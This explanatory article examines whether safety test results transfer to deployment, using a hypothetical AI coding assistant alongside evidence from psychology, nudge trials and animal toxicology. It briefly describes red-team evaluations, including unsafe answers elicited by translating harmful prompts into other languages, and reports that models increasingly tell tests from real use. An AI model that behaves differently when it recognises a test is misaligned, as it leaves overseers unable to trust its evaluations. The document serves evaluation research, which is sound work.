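# Whether safety results from controlled tests hold when a system is put to use

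## What it means for a safety result to transfer

A safety result transfers when a property shown in a controlled test also holds in deployment, to the degree that the decision at hand requires. In a controlled test, such as a drug trial in a teaching hospital or a fixed list of questions for a chatbot, the tester chooses the inputs, surroundings and measurements. Deployment is the setting where people actually use the drug or system, with its own tools, institutions and pressures. Since at least the 1950s, researchers in education, medicine and economics have studied whether results transfer, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on this transfer whenever they release a system based on its test results.

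### A clean test and a million users

Suppose a company has built a coding assistant, a program that writes and changes software on request. The company gives it 520 prompts that ask for something harmful, such as code to steal passwords, and it produces no harmful output. (The number is realistic. AdvBench, a public list of prompts for such tests, has 520, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses it as a worked example.) The company wants to conclude that the assistant is safe for a million users.

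Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. On 520 test prompts, the assistant gave no harmful output.
2. The test was sound: an unsafe assistant would have failed on some of these prompts, and the scoring would have caught the failures.
3. Use by a million people resembles the test in every respect that affects whether harmful output occurs.
4. So harmful output will be rare enough among a million users to justify release.

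The test supplies the first premise, and good design can support the claim that the test was sound. The 520 transcripts do not support the premise that deployment will resemble the test, because that premise is about a million people whom nobody has observed yet. Another 5,000 prompts of the same kind would not support it either. Kaur gives two requirements for closing this gap. The test inputs have to represent the inputs of deployment, and a pass has to reflect a lasting property of the system rather than practice on those particular prompts.

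*What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) describes any inference of this kind as drawing a conclusion about a target population from evidence about a study population, using assumptions about how the two relate. Those assumptions need support from background knowledge or extra evidence. Predicting how large a treatment's effect will be in a new place takes more support than predicting that it will have some effect. The claim "safe for a million users" also needs more support, since it implies a tolerable rate of harm, whether or not the company has written one down.

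The assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and that its developer has then trained further to follow requests. An agent is a language model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and is allowed to take many steps toward a goal before it reports back. An evaluation is a controlled test of a model's capabilities or propensities. A capability is something the model can do when a tester tries hard to get it to, and a propensity is what the model tends to do under given conditions. One reproducible success is enough to prove a capability, but a propensity is a rate, which changes with the conditions. Kaur notes that a measured harm rate changes with the prompting method or the scoring rule, even when the model is the same. The company's claim about its coding assistant is about propensity.

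CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates evaluations of a model's outputs alone from evaluations of what people manage to do with the model. It puts red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and look for inputs that get past the safeguards, in the second group. Developers publish the results of both kinds of evaluation in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. A reader would most likely find the perfect score on 520 prompts there.

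### Validity, efficacy and extrapolation

In 1957 the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity, and Reiss (2018) reprints his definitions in *Against external validity*. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment itself. External validity concerns which populations, settings and variables the effect extends to. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, kept the distinction and called internal validity the minimum needed to interpret an experiment. The coding assistant's perfect test result would lack internal validity if a software fault had cut its answers short before the harmful part. The result would have internal validity but lack external validity if the assistant did refuse all 520 requests but then complied with the different requests that users sent.

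A safety result can hold for the people tested but fail for others, as happened with pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) recounts that their makers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. The calibration was sound for those people. But in 2020, after the devices had been in clinical use for decades, a team of physicians reported that they read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

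Campbell and Stanley thought statistics could deal with internal validity but could not fully settle external validity. Strictly speaking, an experiment shows an effect only under the conditions in which it was run, which in their account include the pupils' age and region, the barometric pressure and even the orientation of the stars. Researchers ignore the stars because of past experience; the experiment itself adds no evidence that they are irrelevant. In research on iron bars, the sensible guesses would be different. Weighing a bar beforehand does it no harm, but its orientation in a magnetic field might matter a great deal. Generalising therefore means guessing which features matter and then checking the guess under new conditions. Campbell and Stanley also warned that a design that improves one kind of validity often damages the other.

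In political science, *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) divides the concept further, into generalizability, when the sample comes from the population of interest, and transportability, when the conclusion is about some other population. The company wrote its 520 prompts itself instead of drawing them at random from its users' requests, so it faces the harder problem, transportability. The distinction seems to have had little effect on practice. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals and found that about 65 percent touched on external validity, but only an exceptional few discussed it separately.

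Medicine makes a similar distinction between efficacy and effectiveness. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, defines efficacy as the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness as the extent to which it does so under the usual circumstances of care. Efficacy is necessary for effectiveness but does not guarantee it. *Tempering implementation optimism* illustrates both with one drug. An efficacy trial gives it in hospital, in precise doses, to carefully selected patients, while an effectiveness trial follows patients who have other illnesses, varied habits and ordinary supervision. Haynes wrote that almost all clinical trials assess efficacy. Older texts may use the words differently. Haynes credits these definitions to the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane, but according to *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention*,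 Cochrane called the pair "effectiveness" and "efficiency", and the present usage follows a 1986 paper by Brian Flay.

Efficacy trials are an imperfect parallel for AI safety tests. An efficacy trial tests a treatment under the best conditions, whereas a company that sends its assistant 520 malicious prompts is trying to create the worst. The company could argue that an assistant that behaves safely in a harsh test will also behave safely in milder everyday use. That argument would be good if the test were harsher than use in every respect that matters, but judging whether it is again requires asking how the test resembles use.

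Philosophers of science distinguish the model system, which researchers study, from the target, which they want to learn about. A laboratory rat is a model system; "model" here does not mean an AI model. The philosopher Daniel Steel, quoted by Reiss, defines extrapolation as starting from knowledge of a causal relationship in one population and trying to reach a reliable conclusion about that relationship in a different one. Only some differences between the two populations matter, Reiss explains, namely those that affect the features that make the relationship hold. For example, toxicity depends on the digestive system, so differences in digestion matter to a claim about whether a substance is toxic.

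This leads to a difficulty that Steel named the extrapolator's circle. To trust that a result in rats holds for people, a toxicologist has to know that the human body handles the substance in the same way. But anyone who knew that in enough detail would already know whether the substance poisons people, and would not need the rat study. The coding company has the same problem. To show that its 520 prompts represent a million users, it would need to know what those users ask and how the assistant answers them, and then it would not need the test. Khosrowi prefers to call the problem a bind, because it is often not strictly a circle. The toxicologist does not need to know the answer in advance, but does need to know enough about people to reach it confidently without the rat study. Khosrowi adds that the problem comes in degrees, so knowledge of the target can make a test result less important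 without making it useless. A company that knows little about its customers beyond the languages they write in can still learn a lot from a test.

### Four differences between test and use

An AI system's use may differ from its test in four ways: the inputs may be different, the surroundings may be different, the system itself may have changed, or the system may have behaved differently because it was being tested.

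In a small experiment on inputs, Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, 100 requests from a standard list of harmful ones, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad set aside 25 requests about copyrighted text, because the model could not write fluent Yoruba song lyrics even if it was willing to. On the remaining 75, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in the other five languages. The evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because the 375 are the same 75 requests in five languages, and another program labelled the answers and no native speakers checked its labels. Still, a company that tested this model only in English would have found no unsafe answers and could have mistaken a fairly mild test for a worst case.

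A system's surroundings include the tools, institutions and other people around it. In 1993 the security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines. Cryptographers had judged such systems by their mathematics, which held up. According to Gaikwad's summary, almost all the fraud exploited faulty implementation, deployment mistakes or human procedures. Similarly, a coding assistant that only prints its code in a test may have permission to run that code when used inside a customer's network.

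The system can also change between test and use. An agent consists of a model, a scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) and a budget for how much work it may do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) discusses a limit on how much text an agent may process. That limit becomes a problem of external validity if a benchmark measures one combination of model, scaffold and budget, because a customer who pays for a larger budget is using an agent that the benchmark did not test. Updates, changed settings and anything the system learns or stores after release also make the system in use different from the one tested.

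Finally, a system may behave differently because it is being tested. Campbell and Stanley saw this in schools, where pupils who know they are in an experiment try to work out what the experimenter wants. They admired a 1958 study that used ordinary examinations in 74 teachers' classes to test whether teachers' written comments improve later results. As far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 students knew about the study. AI models now present a version of the same problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

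### Why safety is harder to transfer than performance

A moderate mismatch between test and use can invalidate a safety claim while barely affecting a performance claim, because a safety claim describes what will not happen and a performance claim describes what usually happens. Suppose the coding assistant solves 80 percent of tasks in a test and produces no harmful outputs. A million users then send it one request each, and 1 percent of those requests are of a kind that the test left out. If the assistant fails all 10,000 of them, its success rate falls only to 79.2 percent. If it responds harmfully to one in ten of them, its users receive 1,000 harmful outputs.

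The problem is worse for rare harms. By Kaur's calculation, finding no failures on 520 prompts is good evidence against a harm that occurs once in a hundred prompts, but almost no evidence against one that occurs once in ten thousand. Testers also work from a list of known harms, as Gaikwad notes, while attackers look for exceptions and can go beyond that list. Often testers cannot measure the harm itself. They cannot stage a biological attack to see whether a chatbot would help with one, so they measure proxies, such as whether the model gives accurate laboratory information or shortens planning time. CSET cautions that these are imperfect measures of the risk. Performance problems are also usually easier to notice than safety problems, since a programmer whose code does not run will complain, but the victim of a harmful output may never learn where it came from.

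### Five views

The company with the clean sheet could take any of five positions on what to do next:

- It may assume that the result holds for its users unless somebody gives a specific reason to doubt it.
- It may measure the known differences between the test and its users, and calculate from them what the result implies for use.
- It may study the particular setting where people will use the assistant, and let that study settle whether the test result is any use there.
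- It may shape the deployment to match the test, so that little is left to extrapolate.
- It may hold that only a record of actual use can establish that the assistant is safe.

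## The view that results transfer unless there is a reason to doubt it

The coding company's simplest option is to assume that its clean test result holds for its users until somebody gives it a reason to doubt that. Reiss calls this simple induction and cites a 2013 paper by Post and colleagues as an example. In a 1999 article, Starmer similarly shifts the burden of proof to the person who objects to a generalisation. Reiss thinks simple induction is not so much a strategy as a denial that one is needed. Still, much of science and most of ordinary life depend on it, and its defenders can point to measurements of how well it has worked.

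### Why anyone would presume transfer

Some relations are so stable that a result found anywhere holds practically everywhere. Reiss gives the example of parachutes. People's bones differ in strength, but falling from an aircraft without a parachute does so much damage that those differences hardly matter, so a result from one group of jumpers applies to the rest. Coulomb's law is an even clearer case. Physicists measured in a few laboratories how the force between two electric charges falls with the square of the distance between them, and engineers everywhere use the law without testing it locally. The philosopher Robert Northcott calls relations like these stable, as opposed to fragile.

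Practice would also stop without some presumption of this kind. Every patient differs from the patients in a trial in age, weight, diet and year of treatment, and a doctor who wanted fresh proof for each difference would never prescribe anything. A record of use does not remove the need for the presumption, because a company that has watched its assistant run for a year without harm still has to presume that next year's users will resemble this year's. This is the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction, which Reiss illustrates by asking whether bread, which has always nourished people so far, will do so tomorrow.

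A test always differs from use in some way, so pointing out that they differ is a weak objection. Defenders of this view ask critics to name a difference and explain why it would change the result. For example, a critic could object that a test was run in English when a third of users write in Swahili, because in a small experiment Gaikwad found unsafe answers in translation that did not appear in English. Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982) defended laboratory psychology in a similar way in *External validity is more than skin deep*. They argued that whether results generalise depends more on what participants take the situation to mean than on the laboratory's surface likeness to everyday life.

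Findley and colleagues complain, however, that social scientists routinely fail to question the external validity of studies of Western, rich and democratic countries. They want a study of the United States or France to face the same scrutiny as one of Malawi or Myanmar.

### Applying a theory to a new case

In a more sophisticated version of the view, experiments confirm a general theory, and scientists then deduce from the theory what will happen in the new case. The experimental result itself does not have to transfer. A pair of memory experiments shows how this works:

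1. The theory is that people remember better when the circumstances of recall match the circumstances of learning.
2. It follows that people who learn a list of words in some peculiar setting should recall it best in the same setting. In 1968 Dallett and Wilcox had people study word lists with their heads inside an oddly shaped box full of coloured flashing lights.
3. People recalled the words best when the study and recall conditions were the same, which supported the theory.
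4. It also follows that divers who learn words underwater should recall them better underwater. In 1975 Godden and Baddeley tested divers and found that they did.

The box of flashing lights was meant to test the theory, so it did not need a counterpart in ordinary life, and it has none. Nobody argued from a resemblance between the box and the sea.

This view is central to *In Defense of External Invalidity*, the psychologist Douglas Mook's 1983 defence of artificial experiments. Mook argued that many studies criticised for unrepresentative participants or artificial settings were never meant to generalise. Some test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, while others show that something can occur, even if it rarely does. When a researcher does want to generalise, artificiality may strengthen the case, because an effect that appears under unfavourable conditions is probably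 robust.

Others made related arguments in the same decade. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983), in *Beyond External Validity*, argued that external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when a study is meant to test a theory. Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, asked readers to imagine astronomy with only the naked eye, or chemistry without test tubes. They argued that the other sciences would have been hopelessly paralysed without artificial conditions.

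This defence of experimental science seems right to methodologists of many kinds, but it gives the coding company little help. Deducing what will happen in a new case requires premises about that case as well as a theory. Coulomb's law predicts how a charged particle will move only if the physicist also knows what other charges and forces are acting on it, and physicists are good at listing those. Psychologists have no such list for the memory theory. The theory implies that students will do somewhat better in an examination held in the room where they took the course, but it doesn't settle whether the benefit is large enough to notice beside the effects of sleep, nerves and revision. The company lacks even a well-tested general theory of when language models refuse requests.

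Mook's point about what can occur also supports findings of danger better than findings of safety. A single harmful output proves that a system can produce one, but the company's claim is about how the system tends to behave. The presumption that such a claim will hold in use has to rest on how often test results have carried over.

### The record in psychology

In 1999 the psychologists Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman measured how closely laboratory results match field results. They collected meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies of one question, that gave separate averages for laboratory and field research. This gave them 38 pairs of effects from 21 meta-analyses, on topics such as aggression, leadership and memory. The correlation between the laboratory and field effects was .73, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly.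 They concluded that laboratory research in psychology was producing truth rather than triviality.

Researchers then cited that paper to reassure readers about new laboratory findings. In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, Mitchell (2012) repeated the analysis on a larger scale to test whether it justified that reassurance. Mitchell searched more than 1,100 papers and found 82 meta-analyses and 217 comparisons. Some of these compared less realistic conditions with more realistic ones, such as artificial groups with real groups, rather than strictly comparing laboratory and field. The overall correlation was .71, almost the same as before, when Mitchell excluded one extreme pair, and .64 when that pair was included.

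The average hides a lot of variation:

| Laboratory effects | Pairs | Correlation with field effects | Share that changed sign in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | .71 | 14% |
| Industrial-organisational psychology | 72 | .89 | 3% |
| Personality psychology | 22 | .83 | 5% |
| Social psychology | 80 | .53 | 26% |
| Small effects, all subfields | 112 | .47 | 23% |
| Medium effects, all subfields | 66 | .56 | 6% |
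| Large effects, all subfields | 38 | .83 | 3% |

Much of the agreement between laboratory and field results comes from industrial-organisational psychology, which studies people at work. Without it, the overall correlation falls to .55. In social psychology, about one effect in four reversed direction between the laboratory and the field. In the 1999 data, for example, ingratiation improved people's evaluations in the laboratory studies but slightly worsened them in the field studies.

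Mitchell attributes part of the gap between the subfields to effect size, since social psychologists study more small effects, and a small change is enough to reverse a small effect. This fits the parachute example, where the conclusion rested entirely on the size of the effect. Surface resemblance seems to matter less than one might expect. Laboratory studies of aggression typically use electric shocks or blasts of noise between strangers, which hardly resemble a fight outside a bar. Yet laboratory and field effects correlated at .63 across the 17 comparisons that Mitchell classed as focused on aggression, compared with .28 across 22 comparisons focused on gender.

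### What a correlation leaves open about a single result

Laboratory and field results can be highly correlated across many findings even when each laboratory result is far off. Suppose that five training programmes raise test scores by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points in the laboratory, but change them by −5, 5, 15, 25 and 35 points in real schools. The correlation is a perfect 1 because every laboratory result is too high by the same 15 points. Yet a school that adopts the weakest programme will lower its students' scores.

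In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects had nearly the same average, differing by only .01 when the average effect was .17. But the difference varied widely from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of .18, slightly more than the average effect. If the differences follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution and vary about equally for effects of all sizes, a laboratory effect of .17 will correspond to a field effect between zero and double its size about two times in three.

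When the correlation between laboratory and field effects is .71, knowing the laboratory effect removes less than a third of the typical error in predicting the field effect. Someone who makes the best possible use of the laboratory effect has a typical error √(1 − *r*²) times that of someone who ignores it and always guesses the average field effect, where *r* is the correlation. For *r* = .71, that is 70 percent. The laboratory effect removes more than half of the error in industrial-organisational psychology, but only about 15 percent in social psychology.

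Each of these numbers is also an average over many studies. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman acknowledged that averaging reduces the effect of individual experiments' peculiarities, and that topics only attract enough research for a meta-analysis if they have been fairly successful. A single new laboratory result has neither advantage. They also noted an error in the other direction, because field studies also contain errors, which lower the correlation. In a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, Mitchell concluded that external validity is something "you have to take finding by finding, setting by setting."

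In research on work, laboratory and real-world effect sizes agree closely. The essay *Do effect sizes in psychology laboratory experiments mean anything in reality* argues that laboratory effect sizes do not matter because they do not reliably predict real-world ones, but this looks too strong as a general claim.

### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented to people, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, without changing their options or financial incentives. Academics published many successful trials of nudges, and governments then set up teams to use nudges themselves. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the full trial records of two such teams in the United States, including unpublished trials. They compared 126 of these randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals, covering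 about 505,000 people.

In the journals, nudges raised take-up of whatever they promoted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. Someone who assumed the journal results would transfer would have correctly predicted that nudges increase take-up, but would have overestimated their effect about sixfold.

Most of the gap arose before the move from research to government. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers were ten times less likely to write up and publish a trial if it found no statistically significant effect. This selection inflates published effects more when trials are small. The median nudge in the academic sample had 484 people in its treatment group, and the median trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. By the usual formula, a trial with that sensitivity gives a significant result only if its estimate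 is above roughly 4.4 points. If a nudge's true effect is 2 points, such a trial will find a significant benefit only when chance pushes the estimate to more than double the true effect.

They estimate that the academic average would have been 3.9 points without this selection. Selective publication therefore accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. The academic trials more often used personal contact, for example, and were in different policy areas. Because the government trials were not exact repeats of the academic ones, the comparison cannot show how much less effective a given nudge becomes when a government adopts it.

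The presumption can therefore fail for the coding company's customers even when their use closely resembles the test. If the company ran ten sets of prompts and put only the cleanest result in its system card, that result would be misleading about the other nine sets, let alone about use by a million people.

### Animal tests and human toxicity

Toxicology is the closest of these fields to AI safety, because animal tests exist to keep harmful products away from people. For *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals*, Olson, Betton and colleagues (2000) surveyed 12 drug companies about compounds that had caused significant harm in human trials. They counted harm as significant if it ended the drug's development, limited its dose, required doctors to monitor drug levels or restricted who could take it. The companies reported 221 such toxicities from 150 compounds.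 The companies' toxicologists then checked whether earlier animal studies had shown toxicity in the same organ system.

Animal tests had picked up the drug reactions seen in people in 71 percent of cases. Tests in rodents alone picked up 43 percent, and tests in other animals, mainly dogs, picked up 63 percent. Agreement was best for reactions affecting the blood (91 percent), the gut (85 percent) and the heart and circulation (80 percent). It was lower for the liver (17 of 31 cases, or 55 percent) and lowest for the skin (5 of 14, or 36 percent). Olson and colleagues point out that liver and skin reactions were also the ones that most often ended a drug's development.

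The 71 percent figure is how often animal tests had given a warning about drugs already known to have harmed people. A company whose drug has just passed its animal tests needs to know instead how often such drugs turn out to be harmless in people. Olson and colleagues said their data could not be used to estimate this, because they had collected no cases in which people came to no harm.

Monticello and colleagues (2017), in *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, compared animal test results with the first human trials of 182 molecules. Animals had shown the toxicity in 48 percent of the cases where people were harmed, and the animal tests had been clean in 84 percent of the cases where people were not harmed. When the animal tests were clean, the human trial was also clean 86 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that the absence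 of toxicity in animals strongly predicts its absence in people.

That conclusion needs a comparison with what one would have expected anyway. Their figures imply that people were harmed in about a fifth of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, then:

- In 200, people were harmed. The animals gave a warning in 96 of these and no warning in 104.
- In 800, people were not harmed. The animals gave a false alarm in 128 of these and no warning in 672.

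Of the 776 cases without a warning, 672, or about 87 percent, were harmless. (The difference from the published 86 percent is rounding.) But 80 percent of all cases were harmless, so a clean test raised the chance of safety by six or seven points. Most of the reassurance came from harm being fairly uncommon in these early trials.

Liu and Fan (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison, *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, which drew on two databases covering 7,565 drugs. They used likelihood ratios, which measure how much a test result should change one's estimate of the risk, whatever the starting rate of harm. A ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative, and analysts usually call a ratio above 10 strong. When animals showed a problem, the ratio was often high. For small-molecule drugs, it was about 16 for a shortage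 of certain white blood cells and 10 for anaemia. But when animals showed no problem, most ratios for the broad organ categories were close to 1. Liu and Fan had to estimate the cases without harm, because studies do not measure or report every possible effect.

All three studies may somewhat underestimate how well animal tests predict harm in people, because they include only drugs that reached people. They leave out drugs that companies dropped for poisoning animals, some of which would have poisoned people too. Even so, in toxicology the presumption that results transfer deserves more trust when a test has found a harm than when it has found none. The coding company is relying on 520 harmless answers, so it has weaker grounds for presuming that its result will transfer.

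### Reiss's dilemma and the best reply

Reiss's objection to simple induction concerns what counts as a reason to doubt that a result transfers. If any difference between the study and the target counts, the presumption of transfer never applies, because there is always a difference. If only a compelling reason counts, the presumption allows many bad inferences, because critics usually have some reason for doubt but rarely a compelling one. For example, if a compound poisons rats, nobody has a compelling reason to think it won't harm people, so by simple induction we would conclude that it will. But species vary a great deal in what poisons them, so nobody has good grounds for confidence in that conclusion, and we should admit that we don't know.

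The defender's best reply is that the presumption can be stronger where similar results have carried over more often in the past, and that a stronger presumption needs a stronger reason to defeat it. A manager could fairly ignore a vague worry that offices are different if research on work had found a large effect. Much weaker doubts should be enough to defeat the presumption for a small effect from social psychology, since nearly one in four small effects changes sign. Some evidence suggests that people learn to adjust in this way with experience. DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and nudge practitioners to forecast the average effect in the government trials, which was 1.4 percentage points. The practitioners' median forecast was 1.95, closer than the academics' 4.0.

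This answers the dilemma as Reiss states it, because it allows for reasons that are neither trivial nor compelling. It comes at a price, however. The defender now has to produce a record, so the burden of proof is no longer entirely on the critic. The defender also has to decide which past results count as similar, and the answer can depend heavily on that choice. Industrial-organisational psychology has the best record overall, yet on leadership its laboratory and field effects correlated at only .63, against .93 for leadership research by social psychologists. (Both figures rest on ten pairs or fewer.)

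How strong a correlation needs to be also depends on the decision. Mitchell observes that even a weak correlation may justify pursuing a research idea, while a strong one may not justify a government agency's funding an expensive programme. The coding company would need to know how often assistants with similarly clean test results went on to behave safely among users, and that record would have to be very good to support a claim about rare harms.

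Reiss also objects that simple induction provides no guidance on what to do once it fails, and the reply does not address this. When the critic points out that a third of the users write in Swahili, the company can no longer presume that its result transfers. But it still knows what the difference is and roughly how many users it affects, and it could run the 520 prompts again in Swahili.

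## The view that transfer can be calculated from known differences

Once the company has harm rates for both Swahili and English, it can weight each by that language's share of users to get an overall rate. People who hold the second view treat every difference between test and use as something to measure and correct for.

Two computer scientists, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), give the most developed version of this view in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*. They complain that writers on external validity have mostly listed threats, meaning reasons a result might not hold in a new setting, and have rarely stated the conditions that would justify applying it there. They suspect that researchers do this partly to look prudent and to avoid the attacks that stating an assumption invites.

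### Reweighting a test result

Suppose the company now tests its assistant on 10,000 ordinary tasks and counts how often it misbehaves, say by deleting files the user wanted to keep. Some tasks are short questions, and in others the assistant works for a long time as an agent.

| | Misbehaviour rate | Share of test | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 0.1% | 90% | 40% |
| Long agent tasks | 2% | 10% | 60% |

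The overall rate of misbehaviour in the test is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. With the mix of tasks that customers bring, it is 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.24%. The assistant's rate on each kind of task is the same as before, but a million requests now lead to 12,400 cases of misbehaviour instead of 2,900.

In Pearl and Bareinboim's notation, the calculation is:

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

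- y is the outcome, here misbehaviour.
- do(x) means that somebody sets x, here by handing the task to the new assistant. This differs from merely observing cases of x, because customers who choose the new assistant for themselves might also bring it riskier tasks.
- z is the type of task.
- P(y | do(x), z) is the misbehaviour rate in the test for tasks of type z.
- P∗(z) is the share of tasks in use that are of type z. The asterisk marks the target.
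- Σ_z means multiplying these two numbers for each type of task and adding up the results.
- P∗(y | do(x)), the answer, is the misbehaviour rate in use.

The estimate is less precise than one might expect from a test this large. The 2 percent figure comes from 20 failures in 1,000 long tasks, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1.2 and 3.1 percent, so the rate in use could be from about 0.8 to 1.9 percent. A company that expects mostly long tasks should test mostly long tasks. The formula also adds little to the company's original result of no failures, because reweighting zeros gives zero whatever the mix of tasks. If 52 of the 520 prompts had been long tasks, an assistant that failed 5 percent of long tasks would still have had about a one in fourteen chance of passing them all.

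The calculation goes wrong if the rate within a type changes. Suppose the company has the mix right, but in use the assistant misbehaves in 5 percent of long tasks. The overall rate is then 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.04%, about two and a half times the prediction. This could happen if the rate for long tasks depends on whether the assistant has permission to run code. Say it misbehaves in 6 percent of long tasks with permission and 1 percent without. If it had permission in a fifth of long tasks in the test but has it in four fifths in use, the average rises from 2 percent to 5 percent. A company that had recorded permissions could split the category and calculate the overall rate correctly. But if it kept no such record, or if the assistant behaves differently because it recognises the test, reweighting by length won't help.

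### Drawing the differences

Demographers have reweighted in this way for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim's contribution is a procedure for deciding when it is correct. Their main example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result somebody wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the treatment affects the outcome, and age affects both the outcome and who seeks treatment.
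2. Add a mark pointing at every variable that may work differently in the two cities. Here the only mark points at age. The result is a selection diagram.
3. Delete the arrows that lead into the treatment, since the experimenter decides who gets it, and trace every remaining route from a mark to the outcome.
4. If variables that researchers measured before treatment block all of those routes, use them as z in the formula.

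The analyst makes most of the assumptions by leaving marks out. Leaving the outcome unmarked amounts to assuming that people of the same age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities. The coding company made the same kind of assumption when it used the same misbehaviour rate for long tasks in testing and in use.

The choice of variable also matters. Suppose researchers in both cities recorded language skill but not age. Language skill varies with age and has no effect of its own on the treatment or the outcome. If New Yorkers have different scores because they are older, the Los Angeles result may need adjusting. But if people in the two cities are the same age and New Yorkers learn the language younger, the result applies unchanged, and reweighting by language skill would introduce an error. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so researchers must know why the scores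 differ to decide whether to adjust. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore call transportability a causal notion rather than a statistical one.

Prompt length could mislead the coding company in the same way. Long prompts tend to come with long tasks, so the company might reweight by prompt length. But if customers' prompts are longer only because their software pastes a licence notice into each one, the correction would raise the estimate for no reason.

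When the treatment itself affects z, the weights also have to reflect how z will be distributed in the target after treatment. If z is cholesterol and the treatment is a drug that lowers it, the analyst needs the distribution of cholesterol levels once people in the target take the drug. Task length can also depend on the treatment. If the new assistant takes more steps than the old one to do the same job, records of the old one's use will give the wrong mix of task lengths.

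### When no formula exists

Some differences defeat the method altogether. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this by constructing two imaginary worlds that agree on everything a researcher could measure but disagree on the answer. Their simplest case has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden trait that affects both, and a mark on the outcome. With illness as the outcome, it works like this:

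- Half of all people have the trait. Left to themselves, people with the trait take the treatment, and people without it do not.
- In the study city, people fall ill exactly when their treatment does not match their trait. An experiment that gives everyone the treatment therefore makes half of them ill.
- In the target city, where researchers can only observe, everyone is ill.

Two explanations fit these facts. The target city may have the opposite rule, so that people fall ill when treatment and trait match, and the two always match when people choose for themselves. Or something else in the target city may make everyone ill, whatever their treatment or trait. If the authorities there gave everyone the treatment, half would be ill under the first explanation and all would be ill under the second. Larger samples of the same kinds of data would not show which explanation is correct.

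Bareinboim and Pearl also provide an algorithm that takes any selection diagram and either returns a formula or finds a pattern proving that none exists. An analyst who marks every variable assumes that the two places have no mechanism in common, so nothing carries over and the analyst has to learn the effect from the target alone.

These proofs assume that the analyst knows which variables affect which, but nothing about the form of the effects. *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* covers cases in which the diagram alone gives no answer but further knowledge does. In its Russian roulette example, people in two cities die of other causes at different rates, so the diagram must mark death as differing between the cities. If nobody in the second city plays, the diagram yields no formula for the effect of playing there. But we know that one pull of the trigger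 kills one player in six, whatever other risks they face that year. Playing once would therefore raise a yearly death rate of 1 percent to 17.5 percent, and a rate of 10 percent to 25 percent.

### Comparing mechanisms only where they may differ

Mechanisms in biology are much harder to know than a revolver's, and the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a way to use partial knowledge of them. Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, calls it comparative process tracing. A toxicologist who wants to know whether a result in animals holds for people would take these steps:

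1. Work out, in the animal, the chain of events that leads from the cause to the effect.
2. Identify the stages at which people are likely to differ from the animal in a way that matters.
3. Compare people with the animal at a later stage, where any such difference should show up.
4. If they are alike there, infer that the cause has the same effect in people.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on crops such as maize and peanuts. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People with more exposure have a higher risk of cancer, but that correlation could have another explanation, and a trial would be unethical. The general record of rodent tests is not much help. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, found that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species also does so in a second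 about 75 percent of the time, but aflatoxin is an exception even among rodents.

Toxicologists therefore compared the steps. The body first converts aflatoxin into a reactive substance, a process that is similar in all three species, though faster in mice. The body then makes this substance harmless, which mice do extremely well but rats and people do not. What remains binds to DNA and forms complexes called adducts. Cells with these adducts undergo one particular mutation unusually often. Researchers found this mutation in living rats and in human cells in a dish. They also found it in activated cancer genes in rats given aflatoxin, but not in untreated rats. Steel concludes that the rat is a better model for people than the mouse. AOP-Wiki, a toxicology database of such chains, gives much the same sequence, from reactive substances through adducts and faulty repair to liver cancer.

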